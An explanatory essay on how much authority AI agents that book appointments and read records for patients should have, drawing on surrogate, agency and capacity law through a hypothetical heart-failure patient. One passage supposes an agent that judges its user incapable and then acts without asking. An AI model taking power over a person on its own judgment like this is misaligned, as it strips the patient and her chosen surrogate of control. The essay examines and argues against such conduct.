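# What authority an AI agent acting for a patient should have: lessons from the law of surrogate decision-making

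## What AI agents do for patients, and who may lawfully decide for a patient

Surrogate decision-making is the area of health law and medical ethics that deals with patients who cannot make their own medical choices. Its rules set who may choose for such a patient, what that person may agree to or refuse, and when the power begins and ends. The surrogate is usually a spouse, an adult child or a close friend. In 2026, AI products took over some of the errands that surrogates run, and they now book patients' appointments, read their medical records and check their insurance. Surrogate law is the most developed body of rules about acting for a patient, so it is a sensible place to look when deciding how much authority the software should have, even though nobody wrote it with software in mind.

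An AI agent is software that takes actions for someone, such as booking a patient's appointment with a cardiologist, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent's operator is the company that runs it and sets its terms of service. In law, the principal is the person for whom someone else acts, which in most of what follows is the patient.

### Products in use by late 2026

Of the tasks AI agents do for patients, booking appointments has gone furthest. Zocdoc, a US online marketplace for doctors' appointments, opened its booking system to AI agents on October 28, 2026. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports two conditions: an agent must register with Zocdoc, and it must have the patient's consent before it books or cancels. Zocdoc said AI agent traffic on its platform had grown nearly 30-fold since July. In *Will AI agents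 make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?*, Kharraz (2026), Zocdoc's founder and chief executive, wrote that this traffic had doubled roughly every ten days since early September. That would be about a 30-fold increase by late October, so the two figures roughly agree. Both come from the company, however, and neither shows how much agent traffic there is.

Google's Gemini app had already been able to book through Zocdoc since August. According to Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Partners with Google Gemini for Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking*, adults in the United States could state what care they needed, compare live openings among more than 200,000 providers, and book an in-person or virtual visit without leaving the chat. Meta's personal agent, Muse, followed on December 3. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reports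 that Muse connects to Zocdoc's MCP server, an interface through which AI models can operate another company's software, and that the appointment goes straight onto the provider's calendar. For some insurers, Muse can also look up how much remains of the deductible, the amount a patient must pay before the insurance starts to contribute. Zocdoc told Pennic that bookings by AI agents had doubled about every 12 days since early September.

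Providers pay Zocdoc a fee when it brings them a new patient, and Kharraz says Zocdoc can also generate revenue for eligible AI agent partners. An operator may therefore earn money when its AI agent books through Zocdoc but not when the patient telephones the clinic.

Hospitals have been slower to accept patients' AI agents, and Kharraz called Zocdoc's decision contrarian. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of the health system Emory Healthcare, said in Bruce (2026), *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, that health systems can either block patients' agents or build their own.

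The other large use of AI agents is working with medical records. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began letting US users of ChatGPT connect their medical records and Apple Health data. As an indication of demand, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Once a patient has signed in to a provider's portal and agreed to share the data, ChatGPT can compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since the last appointment. It can also send an unprompted update when a new record arrives. It cannot change the provider's files, and OpenAI says the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment.

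The default permission has changed since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records, and the user could approve each request or allow access permanently. By December, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the default was "Allow low-risk actions", the third of four settings that range from always asking to allowing everything. A patient who never opens the settings menu therefore gives broader permission in December than the same patient would have given in July.

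Other agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, are general personal agents not designed specifically for medicine. A dot has its own computer and works through the apps that its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it keeps making progress between conversations, and the user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that US subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

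None of that is medical, but OpenAI is now bringing Health into Dots. A dot that can read a patient's lab results, use a browser and write emails has most of what it needs to manage someone's care. The same drift is visible in booking apps. Medicare's app directory lists *Zocdoc* as able to retrieve a patient's clinical records as well as make appointments. A patient could end up with a medical AI agent without setting out to get one, just by ticking a few boxes over several months.

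### Whose agent it is

Hospitals run AI agents too, and a patient on the phone may not notice the difference. Amazon Connect Health, which Amazon's cloud division sells to health systems, answers inbound calls and can book a visit, take a refill request and explain parking in a single conversation. Amazon's director of healthcare AI said at a November conference that its customers estimate up to 60 percent of patients' calls concern such routine matters. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that the agents give no clinical advice and pass urgent calls to staff. At UC San Diego Health, the product cut about a minute from calls that had averaged four minutes.

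The caller benefits from all this, but the hospital is the principal. It pays for the system and decides what the system may offer. The patient and the hospital usually want the same thing, but their interests can differ, for example when the earliest appointment is with a competitor across town. Only an AI agent that works for the patient has any reason to look there. An insurer's assistant would presumably lean towards cheaper care. Zocdoc already takes bookings through partners that include Blue Shield of California, an insurer.

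Whom an AI agent acts for depends on whose instructions it follows, and its brand is a poor guide to this. Amazon sells Connect Health to hospitals and also offers patients an assistant, Amazon Health AI, that books through Zocdoc. OpenAI runs Health in ChatGPT for patients, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare organizations' own software for them. From here on, "AI agent" means one that acts for the patient unless the text says otherwise.

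### Errands, records and treatment choices

Patients might hand three kinds of work to an AI agent. The first is appointments and administration, which includes booking, cancelling, refill requests and insurance queries. The second is fetching, reading and forwarding records. The third is making treatment choices, such as whether to have an operation or stop a drug.

OpenAI and Amazon both disclaim making treatment choices, but their tools can still influence them. Lutes and Hughes, in *When the Front Door Is an Algorithm*, point out that a conversational tool frames a decision as well as supplying facts for it. They expect people to ask, for example, whether they can stop taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. This is phrased as a request for information, but a patient who acts on the answer is making a treatment choice. Lutes and Hughes think that an answer based on the patient's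 records should be safer, because it can take account of other drugs and recent test results. It may also persuade the patient that the software has reviewed the chart as a doctor would.

The line between errands and decisions is also easy to cross. The main US text on surrogates is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that binds only in states that adopt it. Its definition of a "health-care decision" includes approving or refusing a test, an operation or a medication, and directing staff to give or withhold mechanical ventilation or artificial nutrition. It also includes selecting or discharging a health-care professional. An AI agent that moves a check-up from Tuesday to Friday has probably not made a health-care decision under this definition. But an agent that picks the patient's new cardiologist has made a choice of a type that the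 Act treats as a health-care decision, even though the patient and the operator may both think of it as booking. Products built on Zocdoc help with this kind of choice.

### The three kinds of surrogate

When an adult cannot consent to treatment and has left no written instructions that clearly cover the situation, clinicians need consent from someone else, called a surrogate. In an emergency with no surrogate available, the law presumes that the patient would agree. A person can become a surrogate in three ways.

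A patient who is still able to decide can appoint a health-care agent by signing a power of attorney for health care, which names the agent and can widen or narrow the agent's powers. *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making* (Pope, 2025) notes that these documents normally leave the health-care agent broad discretion, so the patient's other written instructions serve more as guidance than as orders. US statutes call this person simply the "agent", which is confusing now that the same word is used for software.

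When a patient has named nobody, a statute gives a default surrogate the power to decide. Most US states have such a law. The usual order is spouse or domestic partner, adult child, parent, sibling, and then perhaps other relatives or a close friend. When several people rank equally, as three daughters would, clinicians look for consensus, and some states let them follow the majority. The default rules matter a great deal in practice because many Americans have never signed an advance directive, the general name for documents that appoint a health-care agent or give instructions for future care.

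A court gives a guardian the power to decide for a patient, and its order sets the extent of that power. Pope writes that if a patient already has a guardian with authority over health care, clinicians should turn to that guardian. One purpose of the Uniform Law Commission's Act is to spare most families the court case needed to appoint a guardian.

### Patients who can still decide

Legislators wrote these rules for patients who cannot decide. According to the Uniform Law Commission's preface to the Act, a surrogate's authority typically begins when the patient lacks capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand a particular decision and communicate a choice, and a patient can have it for one decision but not for another.

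Most people who use an AI agent, by contrast, are capable adults who want to avoid waiting on hold. To connect medical records to ChatGPT, a user has to find the right provider, sign in to the portal and complete the consent steps. Someone who can do that can very likely decide whether to see a dermatologist. There will be exceptions, such as a son who sets everything up on his father's account, although OpenAI intends the connected records to be the user's own.

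The main difference is that a surrogate replaces the patient's decision, while an AI agent appears to carry it out. The closest arrangement in the Act may therefore be supported decision-making, in which the patient decides with help from people they choose. Someone could reasonably conclude that surrogate law has no lessons for AI agents, and that a capable patient may use whatever tools they like.

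That conclusion holds only as long as the patient approves each step, which Zocdoc's consent rule seems intended to ensure. But operators also offer standing permissions, and the selling point of a product like Dots is that it acts before anyone asks. When a patient who could decide about each appointment turns on the broadest setting instead, the AI agent exercises judgment in the patient's place, as a surrogate does. The people with the most appointments and refills to manage tend to be old or seriously ill, and they are also the most likely to lose capacity later. A standing instruction to an AI agent can stay in effect after that happens, and none of the products described above has an obvious way to detect the change.

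### An invented example

Ana, a hypothetical patient, is 72, has heart failure and lives alone. She has signed a power of attorney for health care that names her daughter, Inés, as her health-care agent. Ana also uses an AI agent, which can open her patient portal, book visits and request refills. For now she has capacity and makes her own medical decisions.

So the person whom the law recognizes, Inés, is waiting in the wings with no decisions to make, while the software acts for Ana every week. Suppose the heart failure worsens and Ana becomes confused, on some days and not on others. Inés's authority may then begin, at least for some decisions. The AI agent still has its access to the portal and goes on requesting the refills it requested last month. Seven questions follow, and surrogate law has an answer to each of them for Inés:

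1. Who may act for Ana? Could she appoint the AI agent in the way she appointed her daughter?
2. When does the authority begin, and what should happen to the AI agent's permissions on the days when Ana is confused?
3. How far does it reach? Requesting a refill is one thing, and changing the cardiologist or sending her whole record to a stranger is another.
4. By what standard should anyone choose for her: as Ana herself would have chosen, which lawyers call substituted judgment, or as would be best for her?
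5. How loyal must the AI agent's operator be to Ana, if it also earns money from the bookings?
6. Until when does the authority last, and how does Ana take it back?
7. Who checks? A receptionist or a booking platform that receives a request in Ana's name has to decide whether to believe it, and someone has to answer for the mistake if the request was wrong.

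## Whether an AI agent can legally be a patient's surrogate

Ana could not appoint her AI agent the way she appointed Inés. The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 Act requires an "agent" to be an "individual", defined as an adult or an emancipated minor (someone under 18 whom the law treats as an adult), and software is neither. A default surrogate must also be an individual, so the AI agent could not become her surrogate even if Ana had named nobody and had no family.

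Ana could not name the operator, OpenAI, as her health-care agent either, because it is not an individual. OpenAI is a "person" under the Act, a wider term that includes businesses, non-profit bodies and government agencies. Legal personhood would therefore not be enough to make an AI agent a surrogate, since companies already have it and still cannot hold a power of attorney for health care under the Act.

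The drafters' comment explains "individual" as a way of leaving decisions about minors to other state law, so they were probably not thinking of machines. But another provision suggests why a human appointee matters. To appoint a health-care agent, a patient must recognize who the individual is and understand the general nature of their relationship. Ana has known Inés for her daughter's whole life. It is hard to say what recognizing an AI agent would mean when its operator can replace the underlying model overnight, or broaden the default permissions as OpenAI did in 2026.

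The Act's definitions leave one gap. They require only that a guardian be a "person", which could be a company. State guardianship law determines whether a judge may appoint one, and some states already let courts appoint non-profit agencies. The definitions would not stop an operator from applying to be Ana's guardian and then letting its own AI make the choices, though no judge seems likely to agree.

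### Where these rules apply

Delaware, Utah and Oklahoma have enacted the Act. Delaware's governor signed it on September 30, 2024 (BillSponsor, *Delaware Senate Bill 309*, 2024), with an effective date of September 30, 2025 (Plural Policy, *SB 93*, 2025). Utah was the second state to enact it, according to *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Utah's law, in force since January 1, 2026, keeps the definition of "agent" as an individual (Utah Legislature, *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, 2025). *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reported the Oklahoma law in May. A bill in Hawaii would replace the state's older version (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to Health Care*). Other states have their own statutes, which generally also require an adult or an individual.

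English law reaches the same result more directly. Section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the holder of a lasting power of attorney, the English counterpart of the American document, to be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation may hold the power only if the power is limited to property and affairs, so a company could manage Ana's savings but could not make decisions about treating her heart failure. Section 19 sets the same limit for deputies, whom the Court of Protection appoints much as an American court appoints guardians. English law therefore has no exception that would let a corporate guardian make health care decisions.

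Several American states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) groups AI with nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and does not affect existing corporations. North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred every governmental entity, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 excluding AI and software from the meaning of "person" in the state code. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes such laws because none has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court on separation-of-powers grounds.

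Ohio's bill, still pending in June 2026, comes closest to addressing surrogates. Fox News reported that its sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants to keep AI from gaining a spouse's legal powers, such as holding a power of attorney or making medical decisions. Yet the text of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* mentions neither power. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, void any marriage to one, and void their appointment as company officers. Because a spouse usually comes first in the order of default surrogates, the marriage clause would rule out one possible, though improbable, way for an AI to become a surrogate. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel's bill would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

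These laws change little about surrogacy, because the definition of "individual" already excludes software. They matter more to the open question of what the AI agent legally is when it books Ana a visit, if it is not her surrogate. Lawyers have offered three accounts, which differ on who has acted.

### The AI agent as the patient's tool

The oldest account treats the AI agent as a tool, so its acts are Ana's own. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is another model statute, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without an individual's review. Under Section 14, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, the electronic agents of two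 parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. If Ana's AI agent and a clinic's booking system agree on Friday at ten, Ana has an appointment whether or not she has seen it.

The drafters reason that a tool has no will of its own and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents in computer science, which are instruments that add to what people can do, from legal agents, who extend the principal's legal personality.

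The drafters in 1999, however, had in mind software that follows preset instructions, such as a carmaker's system that orders parts automatically. An AI agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, and Desai and Riedl note that its possible actions have no obvious limit. In its work on a model law for automated contracting, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, raised the concern that it may be difficult to explain what such a system did or to trace its output to any party's will. If Ana asked for a check-up and the AI agent ordered an expensive private scan, calling the scan her own act would seem like a fiction.

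A defender of the tool account can answer that responsibility for a tool has never depended on foreseeing everything it does. Someone has to bear the risk of a bad order, and Ana, unlike the clinic, could have narrowed the permissions. The 1999 comment anticipates programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and it allows courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

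That answer is fair for bookings but does not extend to treatment. The 1999 Act covers business, commercial and governmental transactions, and its drafters expected health-care powers of attorney would normally fall outside it. Consent to an operation also differs from agreement to a contract, which two computers can form while both parties are asleep. To have capacity to consent under the 2023 Act, Ana must herself understand the operation's primary risks and benefits.

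### The operator as the true agent

Under agency law, another candidate is the company that operates the AI. Kleinberger (2011) writes that an agent can be a human being or an organization, but not a machine or computer program, even one that serves as a go-between. On this account, the company is Ana's agent for errands and acts through its software much as a travel agency acts through its reservation system.

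The relationship would have to meet the definition of agency that *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. Agency arises when a principal agrees that someone will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. An operator can dispute both the consent and the control. It can argue that selling Ana a subscription did not make it her agent, just as selling spreadsheet software does not make a company its customers' accountant. Its terms may well disclaim any agency, and its staff may not know that she has a cardiologist.

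Courts consider what the parties did as well as what they called their relationship, so a disclaimer would not settle whether the company is Ana's legal agent. The spreadsheet comparison also weakens as the product does more. A company that runs the AI agent on its own servers, shapes what it does between conversations and earns money from the bookings looks more like an intermediary than a toolmaker. If the company is Ana's legal agent, it owes her loyalty. Merely making a tool does not create that duty. The argument that the company is her agent is still weakest on control, because Ana can instruct the software but has little say over the company.

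The best-known dispute does not help to choose between these two accounts. Desai and Riedl recount how an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline then refused to give. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives. Air Canada was responsible under either account, because it had deployed the chatbot and the chatbot answered customers on its behalf. With Ana's AI agent, Ana is responsible under the tool account and the company is responsible under the operator account. Ohio's bill is compatible with both, because it makes the "owner or user" who directed or employed the AI responsible for harm.

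### An agent in substance

A human agent may know more than the principal, exceed the instructions, favor someone else or pass the job on. Kolt starts from these problems of delegation, which an AI agent with some discretion also raises. Agency law developed its rules in response to them, so Kolt argues that the rules can guide the design and regulation of AI agents. This does not require first making software a legal person.

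But agency rules work on people partly because people can lose their fee, their job or a lawsuit. Kolt concedes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Utah's statute might also prevent a court from imposing a duty of loyalty on the AI agent itself. It bars courts from recognizing an AI's legal personhood, which it defines as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person, and a duty of loyalty might be one of those obligations.

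Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software, but they offer a way around both difficulties. They treat that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers design systems to satisfy. If a principal tells a human agent not to cancel any appointments and the agent cancels one anyway, the principal may have to sue. With a software agent, the booking system can block the cancellation. The duty then rests on the people who build and run the systems, and the software acquires no rights or obligations.

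So far, this works better for some rules than for others. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have well-developed ideas about how to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but they have neglected loyalty and the third parties who deal with the agent. For Ana, those third parties are clinics, pharmacies and insurers.

The tool account is probably the best guide to how an American court would treat a mistaken booking today. But the analogy with agency is more useful for deciding what an AI agent should be allowed to do, as a case involving Inés shows.

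### When the surrogate passes on the AI agent's answer

Suppose Ana is in the hospital and too confused to decide, and the cardiologist asks whether to implant a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Inés, who now has authority to decide for Ana, asks Ana's AI agent to choose. The agent has Ana's full medical record and two years of her messages. It recommends against the device, and Inés tells the cardiologist no.

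On the tool account, Inés refused with the help of a tool, and the cardiologist has an answer from the right person. This is formally correct, but it would be equally correct if she had decided by tossing a coin. On the operator account, a company in effect chose Ana's treatment, although Ana never gave it that power and the Act would not have let her. The analogy with agency identifies the problem most precisely, because agency law has a rule about agents who delegate their work.

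Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* of 1958 applies this rule only to discretion, which an agent may not hand to someone else unless the principal has agreed. Inés can send a neighbor to the hospital with a signed form, but she cannot ask the neighbor whether Ana should have the device and treat the reply as final. Ana chose to rely on Inés's judgment, not someone else's, however good. If Ana wants a substitute, the 2023 Act lets her name an alternate health-care agent, who must also be an individual.

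A surrogate may still take advice. The Code of Practice to England's Mental Capacity Act lets the holder of a lasting power of attorney seek expert advice, for example from a doctor about treatment. But the holder generally may not let anyone else make the decision unless the patient authorized this in the document. Inés can ask the AI agent to explain the device, or to find what Ana has written about hospitals.

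One way to tell whether Inés took advice or delegated the decision is to ask what she would have done if the AI agent had recommended the opposite. If she would have passed that recommendation on just as readily, the AI agent made the choice. If she would have stopped, perhaps because Ana had always said she never wanted another operation, Inés was still deciding, even though she followed the recommendation she was given.

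This test may be too strict. Many surrogates do whatever the doctor recommends and would have done the opposite if the doctor had recommended it, yet few people would call that improper delegation. A partial answer is that a doctor's advice is mostly about medicine, such as how likely the device is to prolong Ana's life. It normally leaves open whether Ana would want a longer life with the device. An AI agent with two years of her messages can also offer an answer to that question, which Ana entrusted to her daughter. But the difference is one of degree, since doctors often have a view on what the patient would want too.

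The rule is also hard to enforce, because the cardiologist hears Inés's refusal but cannot see how she arrived at it. Asking for her reasons would help a little, but the AI agent could supply her with fluent reasons along with the answer.

Ana could write in her power of attorney that Inés should follow the AI agent's recommendations. Her permission might lift the bar on delegation, but the software still would not be an individual, so the legal authority would stay with Inés. A court might read the sentence as a health-care instruction, which the 2023 Act defines as a direction that indicates the patient's goals, preferences or wishes about care. It might equally decide that an instruction to follow the software expresses no preference about any treatment. It would be safer for Ana to write that Inés should consult the AI agent and then decide for herself.

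### What can be borrowed without the status

Clinicians can act on Inés's consent because the law gives her decision the force of Ana's. The law gives an AI agent's decision no such force. The limits that surrogate law places on Inés are easier to apply to an AI agent, because a patient can write them into its permissions and an operator can build them into the product. The rule about recognizing an appointee could become a sign-up screen that shows Ana which company runs the AI agent, who pays that company and what the software may do without asking. The rule against delegation could become a design requirement that, when a treatment question comes up, the AI agent set out the options and anything Ana has said about them, and leave the choice to a human. In the document that appoints Inés, Ana can also name who should control the AI agent's settings if Ana no longer can.

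Under the 2023 Act, technology can help a patient without being her surrogate. She can have capacity even if she needs "technological assistance" or supported decision-making to communicate a decision. She may choose any "persons" to help her, and because that word includes businesses, an operator could arguably be a supporter, though it could never be a health-care agent. On a day when Ana is slow but can still follow an explanation, an AI agent might enable her to make the decision herself by going through the defibrillator's risks as many times as she needs.

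## How a patient's capacity starts and stops someone else's authority

Inés can decide for Ana only when Ana cannot decide for herself. To have capacity under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, a patient must be willing and able to communicate a decision, with help if necessary, and must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. An examiner weighs a diagnosis of dementia as evidence, but the diagnosis alone does not establish that the patient lacks capacity.

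The test applies to one decision at a time. The drafters give the example of a patient who can set goals for treatment but cannot choose among the therapies that might meet them. Appointing a health-care agent can require less understanding than a treatment decision, so Ana might be able to name Inés on a day when she could not weigh the risks of a defibrillator. The Act has no capacity test for turning on an AI agent's permissions, and the right one is not obvious. Letting software book check-ups is like signing up for any other service, but letting it choose clinicians is more like making a series of health-care decisions in advance, so Ana would need to understand what kinds of choices she was handing over.

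### How a clinician finds that a patient lacks capacity

The Act presumes that a patient has capacity until a court or a qualified professional finds otherwise. Physicians and psychologists qualify, and states may add physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers with the right training. If none of them is available and the patient needs a prompt decision to avoid death or serious harm, another professional responsible for the patient's care may make the finding. The examiner must assess the patient's current condition, by video if other law allows it, and cannot rely only on earlier notes or a colleague's examination. The examiner then signs a record giving an opinion on the cause, nature, extent and probable duration of the incapacity.

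Clinicians must tell the patient and the surrogate about a finding of incapacity as soon as is reasonably feasible. The patient can object aloud, in writing or by any other act that makes the objection clear. Clinicians must then treat the patient as capable unless the patient withdraws the objection, a court finds incapacity, or a second professional confirms the first finding. They need not wait for any of these if delay would risk imminent death or serious harm. A second opinion is not enough to withhold life-sustaining treatment from a patient who is asking for it. The drafters wanted a court to hear that dispute first, and a court may find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence.

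A finding of incapacity can also lapse without a hearing. The presumption of capacity returns if the condition behind the finding ends, or if a responsible clinician later has good cause to believe that the patient has capacity. The drafters give the example of delirium (a sudden and fluctuating state of confusion) caused by an infection. Once the infection subsides, the finding has no effect, and only a new finding can overcome the presumption.

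### Why an AI agent should not make the finding

Inés may tell the doctors that her mother is not making sense, but she may not make the finding of incapacity herself, even if she is a physician. The Act bars the patient's surrogate, the patient's family and the surrogate's family from making that finding. The comments do not explain why, but one likely reason is that nobody should be able to give themselves power over a patient by declaring the patient incapable.

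An AI agent is not a licensed professional, so it could not make the finding of incapacity. It could also have the same conflict of interest as a surrogate. Suppose Ana's settings include "if I can no longer decide, act without asking me". Software that watched for confusion and then applied this setting would be taking over based on its own judgment that Ana was incapable. It would be less troubling if the software responded to strange messages at three in the morning by asking more questions or alerting someone Ana had chosen, because it would gain no power by doing so. A false alarm could still deprive a capable woman of a tool she relies on and frighten her daughter.

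Researchers are developing ways to monitor cognition through phones. *Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring Assessments as a Cognitive Biomarker of Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes a planned pilot that combines data collected in the background with cognitive tests. If the approach works, it will help detect Alzheimer's disease, but detecting the disease does not establish that someone cannot make a particular decision. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) warns that monitoring can turn from a safety aid into intrusive surveillance, especially when the person cannot fully consent or withdraw. Ana should therefore decide about monitoring while she is well.

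*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models released in late 2025 on 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. Each model read an anonymized summary of the case and chose among several legal outcomes. The best model agreed with a board of three specialists in 86.3 percent of cases. But a program that always recommended full guardianship for mental illness or deficiency would have agreed with the board in 65.8 percent.

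The models did worst when the board had recommended guardianship at the person's own request, on grounds such as old age or serious illness. They were right in only about 30 percent of these cases, and most often chose the more restrictive form instead. The summaries left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, which mattered legally. Even so, choosing too much restriction is the error to worry about in software that monitors its user. The models also had specialists' written findings from examining each person, an advantage Ana's AI agent would lack. Newer models may score higher, but that would not remove the conflict of interest.

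### Authority that begins at incapacity and authority that ends there

Inés's power to make treatment decisions is "springing", meaning that it begins when a professional or a court finds that Ana lacks capacity. It ends if someone later finds that Ana has capacity, or if Ana objects. After an objection, it resumes only if a second professional or a court confirms that she lacks capacity. While Ana has capacity, she can still tell a doctor to do whatever Inés thinks best, but that instruction is Ana's own decision.

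By contrast, an ordinary agent's authority traditionally ends when the principal loses capacity. The reason, which Desai and Riedl quote from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, is that to control an agent, a principal must be able to assess the agent's work, give instructions and revoke the authority. Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, describes the traditional theory that agents should therefore represent only competent people.

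This rule could be harsh on agents who did not know what had happened. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (Mukatis, 1983) explains that under the *Restatement (Second)*, incapacity generally had the same effect as death for as long as it lasted, and death ended an agent's authority even if the agent had no notice of it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), incapacity still ends the agent's authority, but only when the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. State statutes can differ. The Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects someone who acts in good faith under a non-durable written power of attorney without actual knowledge of the incapacity, and does not mention permanence.

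Meiklejohn's account of *Campbell v. United States* shows why courts often upheld what agents had done. Lionel Campbell had given his son a broad power of attorney in 1965. On December 9, 1976, a cerebral hemorrhage left Campbell incapable. The next day the son spent about $155,000 of Campbell's money on a government bond with a face value of $200,000, because an estate could redeem such bonds at face value to pay federal estate tax. Campbell died 23 days later. The government argued that the incapacity had ended the son's authority, but the court ruled for the estate. It stressed that on the day of the purchase the son could not have been certain how long the incapacity would last.

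A principal can avoid the problem with a durable power of attorney, a written document under which the authority continues after the principal loses capacity, or begins then. Nearly every state had a statute allowing this by the time Meiklejohn wrote. An operator might try to get the same result with a clause in its terms of service, but clicking "agree" probably would not meet every state's formal requirements for a power of attorney. Even if it did, the clause could not make the AI agent a surrogate.

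It is also unclear what would count as notice to an AI agent. If the software is only Ana's tool, there is nobody to notify, and its permissions last until someone changes them. If the operator is her legal agent, it may still never find out, because the Act requires clinicians to inform Ana and Inés but not a software company. The company might receive the information only as a document in her connected records that no employee reads.

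*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, identifies the same gap in technical standards. Systems typically check authority when a session starts or when they issue a credential. They have no standard signal for whether the person who gave permission can still authorize, redirect or revoke what the software does. Bucci and colleagues call this the "subject agency state" and want systems to check it each time the software acts. For patients, it is unclear who would send the signal. A hospital could, but then more companies would learn that Ana was confused.

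### Ana in the hospital with delirium

Suppose an ambulance brings Ana to the hospital on a Monday with pneumonia and delirium. Tsui, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *Extremes of baseline cognitive function determine the severity of delirium*, followed 1,510 people aged 70 or over in London. Delirium occurred on at least one day in 45 percent of their 371 hospital admissions and lasted 3.9 days on average. The rate may be lower for 72-year-olds, because the sample included extra people from memory clinics and those admitted were about 81 on average.

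Ana's AI agent has standing instructions to request her heart drugs every month, manage her appointments, collect new records, and find and book a cardiologist with a shorter waiting list. On Monday evening a physician examines her and finds that she cannot make decisions about her treatment, so Inés's authority begins. If the operator is Ana's legal agent, the *Restatement* would probably leave its general authority in place, because nobody has notice that the delirium is permanent and no court has ruled on it. For several days, Inés and the software could both be acting on the same prescription. No statute sets out how to divide the work between them, but the reasons behind the rules suggest a way.

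The AI agent should pause the refill request, because the hospital may have changed the doses and Ana is too unwell to spot a mistake. The *Restatement* supports this with a separate rule that ends an agent's authority when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Ana would be unlikely to want a drug that her doctors had just withdrawn. A few days' pause would do little harm while the ward supplies her medication, but it could do real harm if it continued after she went home, so the AI agent should pass the pending request to Inés or the hospital pharmacist. It should also hold any new instruction from Ana that widens its permissions.

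The AI agent can keep collecting records and can move Thursday's eye test, which Ana will miss anyway. She set up these tasks when she was well, and they are easy to undo and involve no decisions about her treatment. The agent should keep a list of what it did so that she can read it later.

**What passes to Inés.** Inés takes over the treatment decisions that the finding covers. She also chooses the cardiologist if that choice cannot wait, because selecting a health-care professional is a health-care decision. Before clinicians act on a decision by Inés, they must, if possible, tell Ana what it is and who made it. The physician expects the delirium to last only days, so Inés should ask whether the decision about the defibrillator can wait. England's Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding for a patient to consider whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity. The American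 Act does not expressly give Inés control of the AI agent's settings, so it would have been better if Ana had given her that authority in advance.

An operator could let someone Ana has named pause the AI agent but not widen its permissions. That person could abuse this power, as a son might if he thought his mother was too independent. As a safeguard modeled on the Act's procedure for objections, the operator could tell Ana about the pause at once and lift it if she objected, unless a second professional had confirmed that she lacked capacity.

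On Tuesday Ana says that she is fine and that Inés should stop deciding things for her. If this is a clear objection to the finding that Ana lacks capacity, Inés's power stops until a second professional confirms the finding. Doctors can still treat Ana as lacking capacity for an urgent decision.

By Friday the infection has cleared and Ana is herself again, so she is presumed to have capacity. Her doctors should record her recovery and tell both her and Inés, because under the Act Inés's power ends when Ana is found to have capacity. Ana should get control of her AI agent back immediately, without having to pass a test. But the agent should not automatically resume all her old instructions, since her drugs may have changed. It should show her what happened while she was ill and ask which instructions she still wants.

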